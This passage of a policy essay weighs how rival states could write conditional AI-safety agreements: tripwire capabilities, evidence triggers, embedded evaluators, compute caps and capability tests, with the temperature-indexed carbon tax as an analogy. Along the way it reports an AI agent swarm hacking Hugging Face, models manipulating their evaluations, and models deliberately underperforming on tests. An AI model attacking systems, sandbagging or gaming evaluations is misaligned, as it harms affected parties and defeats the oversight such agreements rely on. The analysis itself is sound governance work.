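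Some opponents objected to a carbon tax for reasons unrelated to how much the planet would warm. Robert Bradley, whom Murphy had used as his example of a sceptic, replied on MasterResource that a penny a ton was too high. He did not want government to have any new source of revenue, so tying the tax to measured warming could not win him over.

### The delay between emissions and warming

Emissions warm the planet slowly, so a tax based on past temperatures might rise too late to prevent much of the damage. McKitrick replied that he expected the tropical troposphere to warm before the surface, which would give some notice. He also pointed out that a company planning a pulp mill cares what the tax will be in ten or twenty years, so if it expects warming, it will plan for a high tax while the actual tax is still low.

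Others tried to build this foresight into the design. In 2007 a post on Econlib suggested tying the tax to the price of a futures contract on temperature. The Cato Institute describes another version that combines tradeable permits with a small tax indexed to a basket of climate outcomes. Aliakbari and McKitrick (2018), in *Information aggregation in a prediction market for climate outcomes*, study permits that exempt a company from the tax in a chosen future year. Companies would pay more for a permit if they expected that year to be hot, so its price would amount to a forecast. McKitrick says on his website that the paper shows this forecast would be unbiased.

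These replies work only if investors trust the government to keep to the formula. Murphy did not, because he expected Congress to get used to the revenue and refuse to cut the tax if temperatures fell. It is just as easy to imagine voters who had been promised a low tax repealing it once it rose. McKitrick also accepted that the tax would respond late if the IPCC was right and nobody could yet know it, but argued that no policy can use information before it exists. However, a government can act on a probability before the evidence arrives, as it does when it imposes an unconditional tax.

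### Which thermometer to use

Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist, objected that none of the temperature records was good enough to support such a policy. McKitrick replied that governments should then improve the records before imposing any climate policy. Scientists have since revised several of them. A 2016 revision of the RSS record brought it closer to measurements from weather balloons, which had shown more warming, according to Skeptical Science. NOAA, the US weather and oceans agency, rebuilt its own record, which then showed less warming than before. The old version had shown more warming in the middle of the troposphere than UAH or RSS, while the new one showed slightly less than UAH (McKitrick (2023), in *Is warming accelerating in the troposphere?*). Schmidt, in *A NOAA-STAR dataset is born* (2023), called the new version "quite a radical departure". McKitrick's formula does not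 use the NOAA record, but a tax tied to that record would have fallen after the revision even though the air had not cooled.

The people who keep the records also have opinions about climate policy. Roy Spencer, who helps produce the UAH record, was one of five scientists chosen to write a US Energy Department report on carbon dioxide. Spencer (2025) writes in *The DOE Scientific Report Underpinning the EPA's Decision* that the report provided the scientific basis for the Environmental Protection Agency's decision to reconsider its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. If billions of dollars had depended on his measurements, opponents would surely have alleged that they were biased, though his role in the report is no evidence that they are. Averaging two independent records gives some protection, because an error in one changes the tax by only half as much.

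### Why the idea went untested

McKitrick presented the tax at the House of Lords in 2013, where it alarmed some of the audience, according to The Register (2013). In a foreword to his paper, the economist David Henderson lamented that no government showed any sign of relying mainly on a uniform carbon tax. If governments rejected even an ordinary carbon tax, we can learn little from the failure of McKitrick's version about whether contingent terms are acceptable. Because his version was never adopted, nobody has seen whether sceptics would keep paying as the rate rose.

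Later American designs automatically adjust a carbon tax if emissions miss a target. RFF's *Carbon Tax Adjustment Mechanisms (TAMs)* shows why this might be useful. When 11 economic models simulated the same tax, starting at $25 a ton, the projected cuts in emissions over a decade ranged from 13% to 35%. But these designs deal with uncertainty about how companies and households respond to a price, so they offer little to a sceptic who doubts that emissions do much harm.

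### What carries over to AI

The sliding scale could be useful in an AI agreement. When a tax rises by a dollar or two at a time, sceptics never face one large bill they would be tempted to refuse. States could similarly agree to increase spending on safeguards, or the number of inspectors, in small steps as test results change.

McKitrick also tried to choose a measurement that would move only if greenhouse gases were warming the planet. An equivalent for AI is harder to find, because a climate sceptic expects the temperature and the tax to stay low, while an optimist who thinks AI will be capable but harmless would expect any obligation tied to capability to keep rising.

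AI capability can also change more abruptly than temperature. Even under the highest IPCC forecast, the tax rises by only $24 in a decade, so a three-year average lags only slightly. A single new AI model can bring a sudden jump in capability. If a test score jumped and then stayed level, a three-year average would reflect only a third of the change after one year. A shorter average would respond faster but would give the optimist less protection against false alarms. A government that finds its carbon tax too low can also raise it the next year, but tightening AI restrictions would not help if the error had already led to a permanent loss of human control.

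Companies that pay a carbon tax can't change a satellite reading, and the scientists who produce the readings work outside those companies. AI companies do much of the testing of their own models, so the parties bound by an agreement could influence the results that determine what they owe. Enforcement also differs. A national government can collect a carbon tax from a company that disputes the science, but two states that sign an AI agreement have no government above them to enforce it.

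## Choosing the evidence that activates an obligation

An agreement with an if-then obligation has to name the evidence that triggers it. In McKitrick's carbon tax, a satellite reading would have triggered the obligation automatically. AI has no equivalent instrument, so drafters must decide what counts as evidence, who declares that it has appeared, how early it must appear, and what the parties must then do.

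### Where if-then commitments come from

An *if-then commitment* requires certain safeguards to be in place if an AI model has a certain capability. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays releasing the model, or even building it, until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, calls the capability a *tripwire* in his 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

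Karnofsky's main example is a model that could replace a human expert on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise to make such weapons, and fewer still want to, but this model would advise anyone who could get access to it. The tripwire is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He has in mind someone with a college education but no deep expertise, and with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare.

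If a model can do this, the developer must have two safeguards in place. It may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from extracting the advice. It must also protect the model's *weights*, the numbers learned in training that make up the model, well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't do both must not release the model or even store it, so it would probably have to pause development as it nears the tripwire.

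An ideal test would give ordinary people the model and basic equipment, ask them to make and release a real weapon, and compare them with a group that had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky suggests substitutes. Researchers can set similarly difficult tasks with a harmless pathogen. They can have a human expert play a future model in a chat window to learn where novices most need help. The simplest option is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. A model that answers badly would probably be a poor adviser, but one that answers well might still be unable to guide a novice through the work.

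Karnofsky expected this commitment to appeal both to people who think such a model is imminent and to those who think it will arrive very late, if ever. The first group would get important safeguards soon, while the second would expect to pay for little more than testing. Both groups can sign because they disagree only about when the capability will arrive, and hardly anyone would deny that a reliable weapons adviser is dangerous.

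Other capabilities are more contentious. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists six possible tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyberattacks, one for much cheaper mass persuasion, and one for the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. A government that expects AI to be powerful but harmless could accept the weapons tripwires and still reject the one for AI research, because automated research may be what it is racing to achieve. An if-then commitment on that capability would revive the parties' original disagreement about the risk.

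Karnofsky also wants tripwires only where the safeguards are difficult or costly. If a safeguard is quick and cheap, developers can adopt it as soon as the risk seems somewhat plausible.

### What counts as evidence

A capability test can give a warning before anyone is hurt, but people may not act on it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) observes that the public and policymakers may respond only to concrete harm, and it calls for companies to report incidents, partly to build support for a treaty. But an incident bad enough to convince everyone might be the catastrophe the agreement was meant to prevent, so a useful incident trigger has to respond to near misses.

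In July 2026 a swarm of about 700 OpenAI agents (AI programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), cites the attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* as one of two reasons he now wants AI development to slow down. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

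He also foresaw that others would dismiss the attack because it did little damage or was one company's failure. Parties that interpret a near miss so differently will disagree about whether it should activate an obligation. Drafters can reduce this disagreement by describing the relevant events in advance, for example "an AI system attacks a computer network that nobody instructed it to attack".

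Using an expert body's finding as the trigger is more flexible. Karnofsky acknowledges that risks nobody has yet thought of may matter more than those on today's lists, and a panel of experts could respond to them where a fixed list of tests could not. But a party that accepts such a trigger is agreeing to a judgement it has not yet seen. If the experts have to decide whether the danger is "serious", they must settle the question that the parties agreed to leave open.

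A rate of change may give the earliest warning. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Shlomit Wagman (2026), a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who has worked on international rules against money laundering, suggests watching for rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI performs by itself and for sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities. She also lists unusual increases in computing, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their evaluations, and development practices that make it harder for people to see what the systems are doing.

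Indicators of AI risk differ in how much they reveal. A jump in a company's computing power may only mean that it has raised money. If such a jump is equally likely in a safe world and a dangerous one, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the more optimistic party should not change its estimate of the risk. A model that tries to manipulate its own evaluation is better evidence, because this behaviour is presumably more common in worlds where people are losing control. Drafters who want an early trigger should therefore look for signs that would surprise the optimistic party, and give less weight to signs of progress that both parties expect.

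### Who declares that the trigger has fired

The company that builds a model will usually see the evidence first, and it has the most to lose by reporting it. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) examines how AI developers could all pause if one of them discovered that a model had sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A shared pause gives the company less reason to hide the discovery, because reporting it doesn't put the company behind rivals that carry on. But the company still gives up income from the model, and it can avoid the discovery by testing less thoroughly. States responsible for declaring that their own companies have met a trigger face a similar temptation.

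A joint panel that decides by consensus protects the optimist, because nobody can make the optimist stop without its agreement. But the optimist could also use this veto to demand payment from the pessimist before agreeing that the trigger had fired, which is the kind of bargaining that signing early was supposed to prevent. Drafters can narrow the veto by letting a test result activate the duty automatically, so that the panel decides only whether inspectors ran the test properly.

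Letting either party declare the trigger alone creates the opposite problem. In the numerical example, the pessimist wants the safety measure even if the test gives no warning, so it would declare the trigger whatever the result. The conditional promise would then become the unconditional one that the optimist refused.

This objection is weaker when the duty is small. Scholefield and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows a *challenge inspection* when one member state suspects another of breaking the rules. An AI agreement could similarly let any party demand an inspection but leave the decision to halt training to someone else.

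For the larger decision, the Conditional AI Safety Treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues would rely on outside evaluators, the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to study and test advanced models. The institutes would set a compute threshold and audit models above it during development, with access to the models' inner workings. If they determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to ensure that its development pauses. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues think it needs both the United States and China as members to be effective.

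Their outline does not make clear what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. It says that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which suggests a pause if they are unsure. But it requires a pause only if they determine that the risk is unacceptable, which suggests that uncertainty is not enough. Scholefield and colleagues describe the same split among other researchers. Luca Righetti wants tests that would unambiguously persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous, such as a randomised trial of whether it helps non-experts make a bioweapon, while Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil think developers should have to provide evidence that their models are safe.

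Suppose that, in the numerical example, an institute considers more than a 10% chance of danger unacceptable. If it starts from the pessimist's 40%, it will not approve a model even when the test gives no warning, because its estimate falls only to 12%. If it starts from the optimist's 2%, it would approve the model without any test. After a warning, the estimates rise to 91% and 25%, so the institute would order a pause in either case. The decision therefore depends on who runs the institute if the treaty requires proof of safety, but not if it requires a pause only after a named warning.

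Rival states need this consistency because they may have to rely on each other's institutes. Scholefield and colleagues cite research by Ziosi and others suggesting that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive evaluations only on models from its own country. The United States would then depend on a Chinese institute to report that a Chinese model had crossed the threshold, and China would depend on an American institute for reports on American models.

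Amodei proposes that each leading developer embed a team of outside evaluators from an organisation such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The team would have ongoing access much like an employee's. It would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess finished models and the training process. He compares the team to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Anthropic committed to the plan in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

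Evaluators with this access could notice a warning during training, long before an inspector who sees only the finished model. But Wagman points out that they solve the problem within a company, not between strategic rivals. An American company's arrangement with an American nonprofit gives Beijing little assurance, so a treaty would need evaluators whom both governments accept.

### How early the trigger must fire

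The parties need enough time to act after a warning. Suppose inspectors test a model every three months, a panel takes one month to reach a decision, and the company then needs six months to secure its computers. The safeguards might not be ready until ten months after the model acquires a capability. If catastrophe could follow the capability within six months, safeguards triggered by the capability itself would be ready too late.

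Karnofsky's remedy is a *buffer*, meaning that the obligation takes effect when tests suggest the tripwire capability is fairly near, before it is clearly present. Wagman also warns against waiting until a model can replicate by itself or evade control. She wants the parties to slow or pause specified development steps when agreed indicators show that a dangerous capability is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up.

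Earlier evidence is usually weaker, so the optimist and the pessimist disagree about whether it should activate the obligation. The table compares three triggers, using the estimates and costs from the numerical example. The late trigger requires a clear demonstration of the dangerous capability, and in 60% of dangerous worlds the catastrophe happens before that demonstration. The early trigger requires only the first signs of rapid progress. The original test falls between the two.

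| | Late trigger | Original test | Early trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires in time in dangerous worlds | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| False alarms in safe worlds | 1% | 5% | 30% |
| Optimist's estimate after it fires | 45% | 25% | 6% |
| Optimist's expected gain | +0.6 | +0.95 | −1.2 |
| Pessimist's expected gain | +14.3 | +28.5 | +32.4 |

The pessimist gains most from the early trigger, but the optimist refuses it because it causes too many false alarms. Both parties can accept the late trigger, although it gives the pessimist less than half the benefit of the early one.

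But the optimist, too, would lose 100 units in a catastrophe, so it prefers the original test to the late trigger despite the extra false alarms. An optimist that insists on overwhelming proof may therefore be bargaining against its own interests, unless it has other reasons for wanting the obligation never to bind.

### What the trigger activates

Parties can attach different duties to early and late evidence. A weak warning might require only a notification or an inspection, while stronger ones might require safeguards, slower development and finally a halt. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes a simple version of this in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023. OpenAI could keep developing a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, but could not release it. If the risk remained "critical", OpenAI also had to stop developing the model.

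Suppose that the early trigger in the table only obliges each party to prepare, by admitting inspectors and building safeguards in advance, at a cost of 1 unit. The full measure still waits for the late trigger. Preparation prevents no loss by itself, but it lets the parties act faster, so they are in time in 80% of dangerous worlds instead of 40%. If the early trigger always fires before the late one, the expected gains are:

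Optimist: 1.6 − 0.26 − 0.31 = +1.0

Pessimist: 32 − 3.26 − 0.56 = +28.2

Each line takes the expected loss prevented and subtracts the expected cost of the full measure, then the expected cost of preparing. Both parties do much better than with the late trigger alone. The optimist expects to prepare 31% of the time, nearly always needlessly, but accepts this because preparing costs little. If preparation did not save time, both parties would do slightly worse than with the late trigger alone.

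Governments could slow AI development by degrees, an option between requiring safeguards and imposing a halt. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, suggests that the US government could require companies to devote set shares of their computing to serving customers and to safety research, leaving only the remainder for making their models more capable. If the share for customers reached 100%, the rule would effectively pause frontier development. An agreement could raise the required shares as evidence accumulates, which would spare the optimist a sudden, large sacrifice.

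A halt in a single step also has advantages. Each additional step gives the parties another threshold to argue about, and a danger that develops within weeks may leave no time to go through them all. A single threshold is also easier for inspectors and the public to understand. Multiple steps make most sense when early preparation takes a long time and the danger builds gradually.

Notification is the least demanding of these duties and the only one that the United States and China have begun to set up. They have not said publicly what would activate it. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times. The White House's account of the summit that followed mentioned only a channel for "SI incidents" (quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to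 establish AI communication channel*, 2026). In November, Bessent spoke of "serious incidents" (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

These phrases could cover different kinds of events. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count. The attack on Hugging Face was surely serious, but governments could disagree about whether it threatened national security.

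A low threshold would suit this duty because a false alarm may lead to little more than an awkward phone call. Optimists also have reason to want the channel. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The government whose company ran the agents would need a way to assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack. But reports made under a low threshold could expose security weaknesses that governments would rather hide, so they may report less than they promise.

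According to EconoTimes, Bessent described the channel as one in which each side warns the other about incidents involving its own models. This is self-declaration, and it works only if governments know what their companies have seen. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that they currently don't. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and neither does the White House accord. China's government has broad power over its technology companies but divides oversight among several agencies. Each government needs to require its own companies to report to it before the two can reliably notify each other.

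### Whether the parties can stop at the brink

All these designs let AI development continue until a warning appears. Critics can reasonably object that nobody should rely on stopping just short of danger, because the parties may not recognize that point or may pass it between two tests. The parties may also refuse to stop, which is an enforcement problem.

Karnofsky concedes much of the point about visibility in the Carnegie Endowment primer. It will probably never be possible, he writes, to rule out completely that a model has a tripwire capability, because a different prompt, further training or better tools might reveal abilities that the tests missed. He doubts that the framework can be cautious enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent.

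Karnofsky's partial answer is the *limit eval*, the hardest test of a capability that researchers could in principle run within a year or so. For the weapons adviser, the model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. A model that passes may still lack the dangerous capability, but researchers would have no practical test left that could show this. Karnofsky argues that developers should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly. Under this rule, they stop without waiting for proof of danger.

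The risk that a model passes the brink between tests depends partly on how fast capabilities grow. If they grow more slowly, a model changes less between inspections, and the trigger can be set closer to the danger without being too late. Wagman advises governments to negotiate when to brake rather than how fast AI should move, because she considers a permanent global speed limit less realistic. Amodei includes speed limits in his November outline for legislation, to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. An agreement could combine the two ideas by having an early warning activate a speed limit, which would give inspectors more time to detect the stronger evidence needed for a halt.

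Neither government has accepted even this much. After the September summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

No trigger helps if catastrophe comes without a usable warning. A pessimist who thinks this is likely should be reluctant to settle for a late trigger, especially if the other party would treat the fact that it hasn't been met as permission to continue. In the numerical example, the late trigger is worth 14.3 units to the pessimist. If the pessimist instead paid the optimist 9 units to take the measure immediately, the pessimist would be left with 21 units, and the optimist would also do slightly better than under the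 late trigger.

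## Using compute and capability measures instead of risk probabilities

Parties that disagree about the risk of catastrophe can define an obligation that applies above a set level of compute or capability, since no inspector can measure the probability of catastrophe. But these measures are only proxies for risk, so the risk can keep rising even while a party stays within the limit.

### What arms control treaties counted

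The treaty that the naval powers negotiated in Washington in 1922 limited the displacement of warships, in tons, and the calibre of their guns. The powers had no way to measure how threatening a fleet was, but they could check each other's tonnage and guns because a battleship is hard to hide. They exchanged inventories of their largest ships and promised notice when they replaced one. The limits were below what the navies already had, so they had to scrap dozens of ships, which the treaty listed by name. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) cites the treaty as a precedent in its draft AI agreement of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

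Scher and colleagues also cite two Cold War treaties that set limits on things the other side could detect. SALT I, signed in 1972, froze the number of launchers for strategic ballistic missiles. Satellites could photograph a missile silo, but not the warheads inside it. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Distant instruments can record the ground shaking from a large explosion. An earlier test ban, in 1963, did not cover underground tests because they were hard to detect.

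A tonnage figure also leaves less to argue about than a phrase such as "excessively large". But states compete in whatever the treaty doesn't limit. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, so both superpowers fitted several warheads to each missile and their arsenals kept growing. The Washington treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, and navies built more of them. An AI company bound by a limit on training compute has a similar incentive to make its models more capable in other ways.

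The chips used to train AI models take up space and use a lot of power, which helps inspectors find them. Inspectors can estimate the total training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of the time they are busy and the length of the run. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 10,000 advanced chips is probably fairly easy to find, but one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

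The parties also need a rule for counting operations. A chip can do more operations per second if each one is less precise, so a company might try to shrink its official total by changing the number format. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. The MIRI draft converts operations to a 16-bit standard or counts them as performed, whichever gives the higher total, so a company could not shrink its total by switching to 8-bit arithmetic.

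### What each compute limit activates

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), according to the European Commission's *Article 51*. The Act classifies such a model as posing "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, attack it to find weaknesses, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

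California and New York passed laws in 2025 that use a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The laws mainly require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Neither these laws nor the European one stops a company from training a larger model.

The draft treaties set lower limits and attach much heavier duties to them:

| Limit in FLOP | Where it appears | What applies above it |
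|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | Miotti | Safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits |
| 10²² | Scher and colleagues | Advance report, and approval by American and Chinese inspectors |
| 10²³ | Scher and colleagues | Ban on further training of existing models |
| 10²⁴ | Both drafts | Ban on training new models |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
| 10²⁶ | California and New York | Published safety plans, incident reports |

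Both drafts would ban training at a scale that companies passed some time ago. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Miotti's treaty would also ban the possession and use of models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and MIRI counted 50 to 100 of these by mid-2025. The MIRI draft would let people keep using them and restrict only further training, since anyone can already download many of them.

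For training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft requires a company to hand over its training code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the company may use only techniques on an approved list. A companion version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more lenient. Its *Article IV* lets a run go ahead if the international agency hasn't replied within 30 days, though the agency can extend the deadline. This matters a lot to an optimist who fears that a rival's inspectors would block every run.

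Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit capability directly. They limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training, while a company knows roughly how much compute it will use. European law relies on this advance knowledge. Developers must notify regulators within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, and they may learn this before training ends because they allocate compute in advance (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*).

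### How a fixed compute limit loosens

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed compute limit permits more capable models every year. If training efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a run at the limit achieves as much as a run *g*ᵗ times larger would have achieved at the start. Its *effective compute* has grown by a factor of *g*ᵗ, so the parties would have to divide the limit by *g*ᵗ to keep effective compute constant.

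For a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, this gives the following after three years:

| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in permitted effective compute | Limit needed to stand still |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8× | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3× | 27× | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 6× | 216× | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 10× | 1,000× | 10²² |
| 50× | 125,000× | 8 × 10¹⁹ |

Every rate in the table has some support. The MIRI draft uses a threefold gain, based on a 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) reach a central estimate of six in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They measured how much capability rises with compute within families of models that share a training recipe, then attributed the rest of the progress at the frontier to better methods. They had enough data for only three families, all from Meta, and the estimates ranged from no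 improvement to a fiftyfold gain.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. The post's best guess is ten, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between two and fifty, though its writer admits that the guess might change from one day to the next. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and found gains of 16 to 60 times a year, including improvements made after the initial training. A commenter on the LessWrong copy argued that this is an overestimate.

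Even if the parties agree to lower the compute limit as algorithms improve, they still have to agree on how fast to lower it. At the slow end of Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress, the limit falls to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years. At the fast end, it falls to a level more than 15,000 times lower than that. A pessimist has reason to assume fast progress because setting the limit too high could be fatal, while an optimist who wants to keep training has reason to assume slow progress. The evidence is too weak to prove either wrong.

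Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the threefold annual rate. One such discovery could overtake a treaty that lowered its limit by a fixed percentage each year.

There is some evidence that a cap on training compute would slow the efficiency gains that weaken it over time, but not enough for a pessimist to rely on. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that these gains depend heavily on scale. The move to transformers from an older design accounts for 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) at 2023 levels of compute, and it helps large training runs much more than small ones. If companies couldn't train larger models, they would miss some of these gains. But the experiments used small models,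 and the researchers extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI also points out that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data.

Compute limits eventually become impossible to enforce if the compute needed to train a model of a given capability keeps falling. The MIRI draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside monitored facilities. A 16-chip cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, by MIRI's calculation, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which is impractically long. If efficiency triples every year, three years later the same cluster could train an equally capable model in about 27 days. This is why the draft also bans some research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues concede that such a ban is controversial and normally a bad idea, and an optimist would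 find it a much larger sacrifice than a cap on the biggest training runs.

Besides using better training methods, a company can get around the limit by letting a finished model do more computing each time it answers a question, which improves its performance without adding to the training total. It can also use *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. A distilled model can stay under the limit unless the rules add the large model's compute to the small model's total.

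### How a capability reading depends on the test

A capability threshold avoids most of these problems. If a model can break into a well-defended network, it doesn't matter how many operations its training took. But the parties need a test of capability, and a test score also depends on things other than the model.

Ho and colleagues note that a model's test scores often depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, how much computing the model may do while answering, and the *scaffold*, the software that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps. A company that wants its model to stay below a threshold could test it with a basic scaffold and little time, and an inspector with a better scaffold could then find the same model above it. The treaty would therefore have to specify the test set-up. The pessimist would want permission to improve the set-up as better scaffolds appear, and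 the optimist would object that this changes the threshold after signature.

Tests also measure only a limited range of ability. Ho and colleagues combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) by assuming that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

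The best models have gained an estimated 0.55 units of capability a year. Suppose that a test's score rises with capability along a logistic curve with a slope, α, of 5, and that a leading model scores 6%. If progress stays steady, the best score will be 50% after one year, 94% after two and 99.6% after three. Capability rises by the same amount each year, but the score hardly moves in the third year and would have hardly moved in the year before the first. A trigger tied to this test therefore gives little warning until the danger is about a year away. Once models score nearly full marks, their scores no longer distinguish a dangerous model from a far more dangerous one.

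The parties can replace an exhausted test with a harder one, but they then have to agree on a new threshold. This is difficult for a very hard test because few models have scored well on it. Ho and colleagues also think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Some benchmarks contain errors that limit the highest possible score. If the answer key were wrong for a tenth of the questions, a trigger set at 95% might never fire.

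Combining many tests on one scale makes the measure last longer. It might also reveal a sudden acceleration in AI progress, which a treaty could use as an early warning. In simulations, Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. However, when there was no acceleration, their method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. Even if acceleration always meant danger and the method never missed it, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.38, or 2.6, while the optimist in the numerical example needs at least 5.4. Ho and colleagues recommend the method for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation. That use would suit a duty to admit inspectors but not a duty to stop.

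The choice of test can also favour one party. In the same data, Anthropic's models did better than expected on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, while Google's did roughly the reverse. A treaty that limited coding scores would bind Anthropic sooner than Google. Each government would prefer a test on which its own companies' models reach the threshold late.

Companies currently want high scores, and some train their models to do well on benchmarks in ways that don't carry over to real work. A treaty that penalised high scores would give them a reason to seek low ones. A model that recognised a test might also deliberately underperform, in which case its low score would be weak evidence of safety.

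The two parties are likely to disagree about how often this happens. In the numerical example, both accept that the test catches 80% of dangers. If the pessimist thinks that dangerous models often hide their abilities and that the test therefore catches only 40%, the conditional promise is worth 14.1 units to the pessimist instead of 28.5. The pessimist would still sign, but would have more reason to hold out for a limit on compute, because a model can't lower the amount of compute by hiding its abilities.

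### The choice of number revives the dispute

Someone still has to decide how high to set the limit. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model, and that the limit should be low because setting it too high could do so much harm. The companion version of their draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, says that its thresholds should be treated "only as guesses". An optimist who thinks catastrophe is improbable at any scale can accept this uncertainty and still favor a higher limit, because a low one would give up useful models for very little added safety.

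The numerical example shows how far apart the parties could be. Suppose that their estimates of 2% and 40% apply to a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, and that both think each tenfold increase in compute doubles the odds of danger. Each wants the ban to begin where its own estimate reaches the break-even probability of 10%:

Optimist: about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP

Pessimist: about 3 × 10²³ FLOP

The pessimist's limit is about 100,000 times lower. If instead each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the odds by ten, the optimist would want a limit of about 5 × 10²⁶ operations and the pessimist about 2 × 10²⁵. The gap would shrink to a factor of 33. Parties with very different estimates can therefore nearly agree on a limit if what they measure is closely related to the danger. Compute probably isn't related closely enough, since the same number of operations can produce very different models.

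Without a payment, the limit will probably end up near the optimist's figure, because the pessimist would rather have a high limit than none. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest runs would take about three and a half years to grow from 10²⁶ to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and a treaty limit at the higher figure would not restrict anyone until then.

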